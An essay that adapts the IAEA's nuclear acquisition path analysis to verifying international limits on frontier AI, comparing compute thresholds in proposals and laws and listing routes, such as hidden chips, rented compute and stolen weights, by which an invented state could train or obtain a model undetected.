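# Listing the routes to frontier AI capability for verification

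## Acquisition paths in nuclear inspection and the basic terms of AI training

Nuclear inspectors use acquisition path analysis to work out how a state could obtain the material for a nuclear weapon. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that checks whether states keep their promises to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. No inspectorate can watch a whole country, so it starts planning by asking which ways of cheating its inspectors must watch for.

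An agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence would raise the same question. A state that had promised not to train any AI model above a certain size might train one anyway on unreported chips or on chips rented abroad, or it might copy a model that someone else had trained. Someone has to list these routes before anyone can look for them. The IAEA has done this for nuclear material, in one form or another, since the 1980s, so the nuclear case is the place to start.

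### From paths to an inspection plan

The IAEA calls its checks "safeguards". Most states without nuclear weapons have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful activities. The agency writes a tailored plan for each of these states, called a state-level safeguards approach. It had plans for 133 states at the end of 2022, according to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*. To write a plan, analysts identify the plausible acquisition paths, set and rank technical objectives for the steps along them, and then choose measures to meet those objectives.

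The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines an acquisition path as a sequence of steps by which a state could acquire one "significant quantity" of weapons-usable nuclear material in metallic form. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2014) explains that the analysis does not cover turning the metal into a weapon and does not judge whether the state intends to follow any path. A "plausible" path is one that is technically plausible. This is politically useful because analysts can describe a path for a state such as Finland without accusing it of anything.

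Take an invented state that runs one power reactor on imported low-enriched uranium and has declared no other nuclear plant. Two processes could bring it closer to a weapon. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the few per cent in reactor fuel to weapons-usable levels. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which builds up in the fuel while the reactor runs, from the spent fuel. A small graph of this state's options has three paths:

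- **Spent fuel:** divert spent fuel from the reactor, reprocess it in an undeclared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal.
- **Fresh fuel:** divert fresh fuel before it goes into the reactor, enrich it in an undeclared plant, and turn the uranium into metal.
- **Undeclared uranium:** import uranium without reporting it, enrich it in an undeclared plant, and turn it into metal.

Each step has a technical objective, such as detecting the diversion of spent fuel or detecting undeclared reprocessing. There are fewer objectives than steps because undeclared enrichment lies on two of the paths and one objective covers both. When the agency sets priorities, its analysts consider this overlap, the state's technical ability to complete the path, how close the material at that step is to weapons use, and how well the agency can address the objective.

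The last step is to choose measures for each path. For a path much like the spent-fuel one, the IAEA covers the diversion step with material accounting and inspections. It covers undeclared reprocessing in the shielded cell of a declared research reactor with inspections and checks of the building against its declared design. For undeclared conversion to metal elsewhere in the country, analysts can use open-source information and, where the state has accepted the additional protocol that allows them, visits to places outside the declared facilities. The measures get weaker as the path moves away from declared sites. Where possible, the plan names more than one measure for an objective so that planners can compare costs.

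The agency learned to write the objectives down after leaving them out of its older rulebook, the Safeguards Criteria. The Criteria were also based on an analysis of paths, but they listed only the activities that inspectors were to carry out at each type of facility. Inspectors then concentrated on completing those activities and lost sight of their purpose.

The agency carries out full acquisition path analysis only for states with comprehensive agreements. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements that cover selected facilities, and for them the agency considers only how material could leave safeguards at those facilities. An AI agreement would presumably need its fullest analysis in the states with the most chips, but nuclear inspectors have little practice in doing full analysis for the equivalent states, those with nuclear weapons.

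### How much, how soon and how surely

An objective such as "detect the diversion of spent fuel" is too vague to plan from. Nobody can promise to notice a missing gram, and noticing a missing tonne ten years later is no help. The IAEA therefore sets numerical goals for how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect and how quickly.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. It differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for losses in processing. The conversion time is the time needed to turn a given material into finished metal components. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should be able to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The first two columns of figures below come from the glossary, and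 the timeliness goals come from the 2014 report.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
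| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 (10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 t | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals equal or exceed the upper end of the conversion times. The gap is wide for metal. On these figures, a state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly check could have its components ready about three weeks before the next one. But the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that every plant the state needs already exists, that the state has tested its processes, and that the non-nuclear parts of the device are finished. They also exclude time for transport and final assembly.

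The last number is the probability of detection, which the Safeguards Criteria divide into low (20 per cent), medium (50 per cent) and high (90 per cent), with the higher levels for material closer to weapons use. In the newer state-level plans, each technical objective has a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a stated period. An objective for AI would also need an amount, a deadline and a probability.

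Targets for single steps still leave open how well the inspectors cover the path as a whole. A state has to complete every step, and the inspectors need to catch only one. If the chances of detection at different steps are independent, the chance of missing the whole path is the product of the chances of missing each step. Suppose the goal for a three-step path were 90 per cent. The inspectors could meet it with 90 per cent at one step and nothing at the other two, or with about 54 per cent at each of the three, since 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is roughly 0.1. Planners can then put the effort where detection is cheap. (Independence is a generous assumption. A state that hides one step well may hide the others well for the same reason.)

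*PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software the agency now has for this, which the group of analysts responsible for a state uses to carry out the path analysis and apply the agency's path coverage goals in a standard way. The analysts set performance targets for the steps that together meet the goal for the path, and Pathfinder then calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection needed to meet those targets. The lack of a way to do this last calculation was a known gap, and the IAEA (2018) had listed developing one among the top priorities in its research plan.

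### The graph method and the inspection game

Listner, Canty and colleagues, a group at the German research centre in Jülich with two outside consultants, took the idea further in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* by writing the whole analysis as mathematics. They proposed a three-stage procedure, meant to be reproducible by anyone, to replace what they call "reasoning-with-words" approaches.

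The analysis begins with a network in which each node is a form of material, such as spent fuel or plutonium metal, and each edge is a process that turns one form into another. There are four kinds of edge: diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, processing in a clandestine facility, and undeclared import. If the state has no declared enrichment plant, the analyst deletes the edges for misusing one, but the edges for clandestine enrichment stay in every state's network. Experts then grade each edge from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) on technical difficulty, time and cost, and the mean of the three grades is the edge's weight.

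Next, a program searches the graph for every path from the origin to weapons-usable material. The length $l_i$ of path $i$ is the sum of its edge weights, so shorter paths are more attractive. The program also keeps the long paths, because a state that is cheating may choose a path that an engineer would consider poor.

The third stage shows why. Listner and colleagues treat inspection as a game between the state and the inspectorate. The state chooses a path or chooses to comply, and the inspectorate chooses a combination of technical objectives. Success along path $i$ is worth $d_i = l_1/l_i$ to the state, where $l_1$ is the length of the shortest path, and getting caught costs it $b$. If $\beta_i$ is the chance that the inspectors miss path $i$, obtained by multiplying the chances of a miss along its edges, the state can expect

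$$d_i\beta_i - b(1-\beta_i).$$

The grades in this example of the three-path state are invented. Diversion of either spent or fresh fuel has weight 1, undeclared import 2, reprocessing 2, enrichment 3 and conversion to metal 1. The inspectors detect spent-fuel diversion with a probability of 90 per cent, fresh-fuel diversion with 50 per cent, and undeclared import, reprocessing and enrichment with 20 per cent each. They cannot detect conversion. If $b$ is 1 and we ignore false alarms, compliance is worth zero.

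| Path | Length | Value of success | Chance of a miss | State's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | 4 | 1.00 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | −0.84 |
| Fresh fuel | 5 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | −0.28 |
| Undeclared uranium | 6 | 0.67 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | +0.07 |

The most technically difficult path is the only one worth taking, because it involves no declared facility. An inspectorate that ranked paths only by technical ease would have focused on the wrong paths.

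By the same formula, cheating stops being worthwhile when the detection probability reaches $d_i/(b+d_i)$. For the easiest path, this threshold is 50 per cent when $b = 1$ and 10 per cent when $b = 9$. It therefore depends heavily on how much the state minds getting caught, which nobody can measure. If $b$ were 2 in the example above, the undeclared path would no longer be worthwhile.

In the full method, the inspectorate has payoffs too, and the program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The inspectorate's payoff at equilibrium becomes an effectiveness score, which is 0 per cent if the state cheats with no possibility of detection and 100 per cent if it almost surely complies and no false alarm occurs. The analyst can repeat the calculation under different cost limits to find the cheapest set of objectives that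 reaches a given score.

All this requires a detection probability for every edge, but half of the kinds of edge have none. Models exist for diversion and misuse at declared facilities. For clandestine plants and undeclared imports, Listner and colleagues call estimating the probability an unsolved task, because the plant could be anywhere in the country and it is unclear which signs would point to it. They propose four ways forward and find a serious fault in each.

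The simplest proposal is to assume by analogy that if a full set of measures catches 90 per cent of violations at declared sites, a full set catches 90 per cent elsewhere too, and half a set catches 45 per cent. This is easy to explain but almost impossible to validate. A Bayesian model would update the probability of a clandestine activity as evidence came in, but it needs a starting probability. Giving every state the same one would be fair but would hardly reflect reality. Counting past cases gives very few data points and leaves out violations that nobody has discovered. The remaining proposal splits the analysis of information into five stages, from planning to reporting, and estimates the errors at each. Even a 10 per cent chance of a miss at every stage compounds to 41 per cent overall, but someone still has to supply the figure for each stage.

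These gaps would be at least as wide for AI, because nobody has decades of inspections at declared sites to draw on. I would keep the method's structure but be suspicious of any single score it produces.

### The trouble with completion times

Speed matters in every version of the analysis. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure in the IAEA's internal guide: gather information about the state's nuclear capabilities, draw the plausible paths, assess the steps along each path, and estimate how long the state would need to complete it. The paper, written by IAEA staff, also reports difficulties in carrying out the procedure and suggests clearer assessment forms and software support.

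Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and historical evidence, and concluded that estimates of completion time can be so uncertain and open to bias that they might undermine the effectiveness and efficiency of safeguards. If analysts think a path takes three years when it takes one, inspectors will visit too seldom. Kim and colleagues described replacing human judgement with algorithms as a contentious remedy, and wanted evidence before anyone settled the matter.

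The older Safeguards Criteria were less exposed to this problem because they did not estimate what a particular state could do. They assumed that the ability to process diverted material might exist anywhere. This crude assumption directs effort toward states that would need years to build the plants, but it leaves no room for an analyst's optimism about a given country. State-level planning directed effort better but gave up some of that protection.

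The IAEA does not seem to have answered Kim and colleagues directly, though some later work is relevant to their complaint. Koudelka, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing a Digitized IAEA Acquisition Path Analyses*, report that the agency asked for reference materials to help its analysts judge whether a state could complete the steps of a path. With Pathfinder, different groups of analysts apply the same procedure. Both should make the estimates more consistent but don't guarantee that they are right, since analysts who use the same procedure and reference materials can also make the same mistake.

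### Why the nuclear list is nearly closed

Despite these problems with numbers, nuclear inspectors can be fairly confident that their list of paths is complete. Every path must yield fissile material, and physics limits the suitable materials, in practice, to plutonium, highly enriched uranium and uranium-233. A state can get them only by taking declared material, misusing a declared plant, running a secret plant or importing something in secret, and a computer program can list the combinations.

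The list can still be incomplete. If analysts leave a process out of the graph, it will be missing from every path, as with the enrichment route that inspectors overlooked in Iraq before 1991. Even the list of materials has needed review. In the late 1990s the IAEA examined the weapons potential of neptunium and americium, and it now has a scheme to monitor facilities that could separate them. But an overlooked process does limited damage to verification. Even an unknown enrichment process takes in uranium and produces enriched uranium, so inspectors who account for the uranium have some chance of noticing.

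### What the AI case needs

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Training is the search for good values for the weights, and it has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, over trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills with more selective material, such as examples of good answers or problems whose solutions a computer can check. Running the finished model is called inference. Inference does not change the weights but still uses chips, and a model that uses more computation on a hard problem at this stage often solves it more reliably.

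All of this runs on specialised chips in data centres. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A common rule of thumb is that a standard pre-training run takes six FLOP per weight per token. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens, therefore needs about $10^{26}$ FLOP.

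The Nvidia H100, a chip often used as a yardstick, can do about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, the number format common in training. Real runs achieve only part of that speed. At 40 per cent of it, 25,000 chips would take about 116 days to do $10^{26}$ FLOP, and 100,000 would take about 29. Fewer chips make a run longer, so a shortage of chips would slow a cheat before it stopped him altogether.

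The amount of computation used to train a model has become the usual proxy for its capability, for two reasons. First, models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and their prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve. Second, inspectors might be able to measure it. Nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, but chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power, and one can estimate in advance what a given number of them could train in a given time.

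Training compute is a much looser measure than a significant quantity, however. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as they are now, whereas better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Post-training and extra compute at inference can also improve a model's performance without another large pre-training run. Finally, anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights gets its capability without any training. Nuclear material cannot be copied this way, and any that is taken from a store will be missing from it.

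So the routes on an AI list don't all depend on a single material. Chips come closest, since even a stolen model needs them to run, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Nobody appears to have published an acquisition path analysis for AI under that name. Anyone writing one would first have to choose which event counts as acquisition, a step that comes before the nuclear inspectors' starting point.

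## Deciding what counts as acquiring frontier AI

Suppose a state copies the weights of the world's best model and runs them on chips it has already declared. If an agreement defines acquisition as finishing a large training run, the state hasn't acquired frontier AI. It has done so, just by copying the weights, if the agreement defines acquisition as holding a model above some level of ability. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, since a significant quantity of plutonium metal is the same however it was produced. Anyone listing the routes to frontier AI has at least four end points to choose from, and each gives a different list.

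### A training run above a threshold

Most proposals define acquiring frontier AI as carrying out a training run above a fixed number of FLOP. Every route is then a way of getting enough chip time: hidden chips, rented chips, undeclared work in a declared data centre, or many small sites working together. Analysts can measure all of these in the same units, and inspectors can look for the chips before the run finishes.

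The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, would rather limit capabilities directly. It chose a FLOP limit for its draft agreement because by the time anyone can test a dangerous model, it may be too late to contain it.

A FLOP limit misses any route that avoids a large training run, such as copying a model or training one with better algorithms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold in a Californian bill from that year.

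Drafters also have to decide which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. In a harder case, a developer uses a very large model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a small model with it. Should some of the large model's FLOP count toward the small model's total? Drafters can answer these questions, but they could reasonably reach different answers.

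California's current law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change toward a model's total compute, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a developer trained a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and later added $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning, California would count $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is over its threshold of $10^{26}$. If an agreement with the same threshold counted each run separately, neither run would cross it, and a state could exceed the limit by splitting training into several runs.

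Lawmakers can also remove a route from a definition as they revise it. New York's RAISE Act originally applied to distilled models, which are smaller models trained to mimic a larger one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out.

As developers train larger models, more training runs cross a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have passed $10^{25}$ FLOP, and between 45 and 148 will have passed $10^{26}$. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given capability falls, so dangerous models may start to appear below the threshold. Raising the threshold would save inspectors some work but exempt more of those models.

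### A test of what the model can do

In principle, a capability test covers every route, because it applies the same standard to any model, whether stolen or trained from scratch.

In practice, inspectors can test only the models they know about, and only after training, so even a perfect test, which nobody has, would give little or no warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for known dangers do nothing about unknown ones.

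A test should stay useful longer than a FLOP threshold, since a task that was dangerous to automate last year is presumably still dangerous this year. But the results can go out of date, because a model that scored below the threshold in one test may pass it in the next, with the same weights, if it gets more time to reason. Testers would have to decide how much inference compute to allow, and users who could pay for more might still get the model past the threshold.

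Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead use tests to adjust a FLOP threshold. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model needed, regulators would lower the threshold, keeping a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This seems a better use of tests than making them the end point, although the paper leaves open which tests to use.

### A model close to the leader

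An agreement could instead count any model within some distance of the current leader. If distance is measured in training compute, the routes and gaps are the same as for a fixed threshold, but the inspectors' workload is much steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

If distance from the frontier is measured by capability, copied and distilled models count too. European law already has a definition of this kind in the EU's AI Act, which, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the set of covered models may therefore change over time.

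A relative threshold lets a model stop counting as frontier AI without becoming any safer. Suppose the largest run so far used $10^{27}$ FLOP and the agreement covers every run within a factor of ten of it, so the threshold is $10^{26}$. Once someone trains with $10^{28}$, the threshold rises to $10^{27}$, and a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ that would have been a violation is now allowed. That could suit rivals who mainly want to stop each other from pulling ahead, but it makes little sense for states that think a particular capability is too dangerous to exist. Inspectors would also need to know what the leader has, and the leader may keep its best model secret.

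### A model and the chips to use it

A stolen copy of a model running on a few chips can do only a limited amount of work. For a state that wants to automate a large part of its economy or its military planning, acquisition arguably means having both the model and enough chips to run it at scale.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes capping both the total compute that goes into a model's output, at $10^{27}$ FLOP, and the speed at which the model runs, at $10^{20}$ FLOP a second, which is roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report systems that run at $10^{18}$ FLOP a second or more, which is about 1,000 H100s.

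This end point covers theft, distillation and open release as well as training, so long as the analyst also lists the ways to get the chips. It misses the harm that a few copies could do. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A model able to automate AI research could speed up algorithmic progress through inference alone. The number of chips that counts as "enough" would also need to fall as chips got faster and models needed less compute to run.

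States with large legal data centres already have the chips, so they need only the model file to reach the end point.

### Models that could be made dangerous

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, wants governments to act well before that stage. In *The Closing Window* a system is "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
- It can substantially help to develop a system that could.
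- Someone could modify it so that it causes such harm directly.
- Someone could modify it so that it helps to develop a directly harmful system.

The conditions about modification matter most for a list of routes. A model that refuses dangerous requests and does badly on every dangerous task would still count as frontier AI if further training could change that. A capability test would therefore have to include serious attempts to modify the model, and the list would have to include routes that first produce a harmless-looking model and then give it a small amount of extra training.

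Barnett treats training as the end point because the later steps are hard to control. Developers routinely make many copies of a model while training it, and nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. Containing a dangerous model would require monitoring even small clusters of chips.

The definition is very broad. A sceptic could fairly object that almost any strong model helps AI research a little, so much depends on how "substantially" is interpreted. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system has crossed this threshold and concludes that governments should act early. Someone who doubts that such systems are near could agree about the measurement problem and still think early action too burdensome.

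### Where proposals and laws draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which give compute thresholds. The lowest is in MIRI's draft treaty, which is set out in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The highest is in both Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a strict limit of $10^{25}$ to Al Ramiah and colleagues, who mention that number only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

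Existing laws impose duties at their thresholds, such as publishing safety plans, but ban nothing. The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and it can amend the threshold. The threshold is $10^{26}$ FLOP in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and in South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

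The last column of the table gives the number of H100s that would reach each threshold in 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ | Ban (monitoring from $10^{22}$) | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ | Closer scrutiny (example figure) | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ | Ban (licence from $10^{25}$) | 290,000 |
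| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ | Ban (reporting from $10^{25}$) | 290,000 |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | 2,900 |
| California | $10^{26}$ | Transparency duties | 29,000 |
| New York, from January 2027 | $10^{26}$ | Transparency and safety duties | 29,000 |
| South Korea | $10^{26}$ | Safety duties | 29,000 |

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and so does the scale of cheating that inspectors would have to find. Breaking a limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take something the size of the largest data centres, while breaking one of $10^{24}$ would take only a few hundred chips. MIRI accepts that larger runs are easier to notice but says it gave this little weight. Its draft would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. But it admits that inspectors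 probably can't monitor clusters of that size reliably.

Public estimates of the compute used in training runs are incomplete, because developers often don't publish it. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Anyone can download either model, and the MIRI draft would forbid training another at that scale. As of April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above $10^{25}$ and two above $10^{26}$. Both counts must be too low by now. A ban at $10^{27}$ would have allowed runs several times larger than almost any that existed when its supporters proposed it.

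MIRI defends the low figure by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so the limit should be cautious. It acknowledges that a limit set too low would give up a great deal of useful AI. The choice between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ therefore depends on how someone weighs that loss against an unknown risk, and measuring FLOP more accurately won't settle it.

The history of these numbers doesn't inspire much confidence either. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommended a global cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Two years later, Miotti and other colleagues proposed $10^{27}$. Algorithms had improved in the meantime, which was a reason to lower the cap. The proposed cap probably rose because the frontier had moved and the old level had come to look politically hopeless.

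### Who is doing the acquiring

The same route looks different depending on who takes it. A state party to the agreement has declared facilities and let inspectors in, but it also controls its own military sites and may have bought chips before the agreement took effect. Barnett warns that states might have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and be unwilling to let anyone track them. This is a problem even for an honest state, because its rivals will want proof that those sites contain no AI chips.

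A state outside the agreement makes no declarations and admits no inspectors, so other countries have to rely on intelligence, export controls and pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The list therefore has to include non-members, though there may be more time to deal with them.

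A company acting without its government is in some ways an easier case, since the police, the tax office and the electricity supplier can all help the inspectors. But it may already own the chips and employ the people who know how to use them. Barnett points out that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract a model's weights from secure hardware. Inspectors would also have to work out whether the government really didn't know.

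Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as organisations, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. That may work well for domestic regulation of a few well-known firms, but a verification list also has to include obscure ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more actors to be able to break an agreement as the compute required falls.

### State A

The running example is an invented country, State A, which has joined an agreement. Its declared data centres hold 200,000 H100-equivalents, meaning hardware with the combined speed of 200,000 H100s. It has promised to declare any training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP. The end point is therefore the moment when an undeclared run passes $10^{26}$ FLOP.

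At 40 per cent of full speed, all of State A's declared chips could reach that level in about two weeks, and a tenth of them would take about five months. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly ten months, and one with 1,000 would need about eight years.

Copying a foreign model would not break any promise State A has made. Its analysts should still include that route, in a separate list of ways to get a model as capable as one trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP. The other parties presumably signed because they worried about what such a model could do, and a copy could do the same things.

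## Drawing up the list of routes

Analysts who study State A need to list the routes to two end points: an undeclared training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and a model as capable as one from such a run. It is safer to start from what goes into a capable model, and ask how State A could get each ingredient, than to write down every way of cheating that anyone has worried about. A list of worries tends to reflect recent news, and nobody can tell when it is complete.

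### From ingredients to routes

Renda, Kim and colleagues explain in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* that nuclear analysts begin with a state's declared facilities and add whatever processes the state would need to complete a path. The analysts draw on the IAEA's Physical Model, a set of documents on the technologies that lead to weapons-usable material and the signs each one leaves. The IAEA's list of steps consists of the four kinds in Listner and colleagues' graph (diversion, misuse, secret processing and undeclared import), plus domestic production of raw uranium or thorium.

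AI has no Physical Model, but the main ingredients are well known. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) names computing, algorithms and data, and argues that if an agreement restricted only computing, progress would continue through the other two. A list of routes should also include existing models, because copying one saves most of the work, and skilled people, because almost every route requires them. For each ingredient, the analyst asks whether State A could make, buy, borrow, copy or do without it.

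| Ingredient | Make | Buy | Borrow | Copy | Do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Build a secret chip plant | Import without reporting | Rent abroad, or use declared chips for undeclared work | – | Train with less computing, or take a finished model |
| Algorithms | Do the research | Hire people who know them | Work with a foreign developer | Read papers, or steal code | Use more computing |
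| Data | Generate it with a model | License it | Share a partner's | Collect it from the web | Reuse what is there |
| Existing models | – | License one | Use one through a paid service | Steal or download the weights | Train from scratch |
| Skilled people | Teach them | Hire them | Second them from companies | – | Have AI systems do the research |

The five nuclear steps fit roughly into the "make", "buy" and "borrow" columns. None involves copying or doing without, so a list of AI routes taken directly from the nuclear one would omit both.

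Few of these cells lead to a capable model on their own. Hiring researchers, for example, gains State A nothing until they have chips to work with. The analyst therefore joins the cells into a graph like the nuclear one. Its nodes are State A's holdings, such as hidden chips or a copied model, instead of forms of material. Any path through the graph to an end point is a route.

Analysts also need to know when to stop splitting routes. A sensible rule is to treat two routes as different if inspectors would have to look for different things. Chips that State A bought before the agreement may sit in the same building as chips it smuggled in afterwards. But the older chips probably left ordinary sales records, while the smuggled ones need a supplier willing to break the rules now, so the two routes get separate entries.

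The next table lists twelve candidate routes for State A, again assuming that chips run at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Route | What State A does | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Trains on declared chips without reporting the run | About 4% of a year's output from its declared chips |
| Diversion | Moves declared chips to a hidden site | 5% of its declared chips for nearly ten months |
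| Old stock | Trains on chips it bought before the agreement and never declared | 10,000 H100-equivalents for nearly ten months |
| Secret imports | Brings in chips without reporting them | The same number of chips, and a supplier |
| Secret manufacture | Makes its own chips | An advanced chip plant |
| Rental | Rents chips in another country | A foreign provider |
| Small sites | Splits one run among many small groups of chips | Training methods that tolerate slow links |
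| Uncounted chips | Trains on consumer graphics chips or others that the agreement does not track | Many more chips, each of them slower |
| Better algorithm | Trains an equally capable model below the threshold | Research and experiments |
| Stolen weights | Copies a foreign developer's model | Access to the weights |
| Distillation | Trains its own model on a foreign model's outputs | Access to that model, and some chips |
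| Open-weight model | Downloads a model and trains it further | A strong enough model, and some chips |

The routes from misuse down to uncounted chips all lead to the same node, enough chip time for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. State A then still needs data, a training method and people. The last four routes bypass that node. Stolen weights lead straight to the second end point, and the other three routes pass through a smaller training run that State A has not promised to declare.

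Almost every route needs people, and inspectors can watch them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. Barnett thinks a government could struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. Both expect this check to weaken if AI systems take over the research.

The graph also changes with the actor. Besides states and established developers, Scher considers rogue academics with few resources. These academics have no declared data centre, so the misuse and diversion routes do not apply to them. Scher expects them to make progress slowly or by finding a new approach, if at all.

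### Striking out the implausible

Inspectors can't prepare for every imaginable route, so analysts need a stated test for deciding which to remove. Under the IAEA's test, as Renda and colleagues describe it, a path is technically plausible if the state in question could acquire at least one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. They distinguish this from feasibility, which requires only that the technology exists, regardless of who might use it.

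A five-year window is too long for AI, because hardly any route would fail the test. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ in five years, which 100 H100s could do in four months. A two-year window, with a new list every year, seems more useful, although the exact length is a matter of judgement.

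For State A, analysts would strike out a route only if it depends on technology that nobody expects to work within two years, costs more than the state could pay, or takes longer than two years to complete. Cost alone will seldom rule out a route, because a government that wants secrecy may accept a price that no company would.

Secret chip manufacture fails this test. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to hide today. Barnett adds that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. Analysts should still record why they excluded the route, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret plants to become feasible if the computing needed for a violation falls far enough.

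Stranger ideas deserve the same treatment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. Power and cooling are manageable. The cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, and undersea cables already carry several times that. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land.

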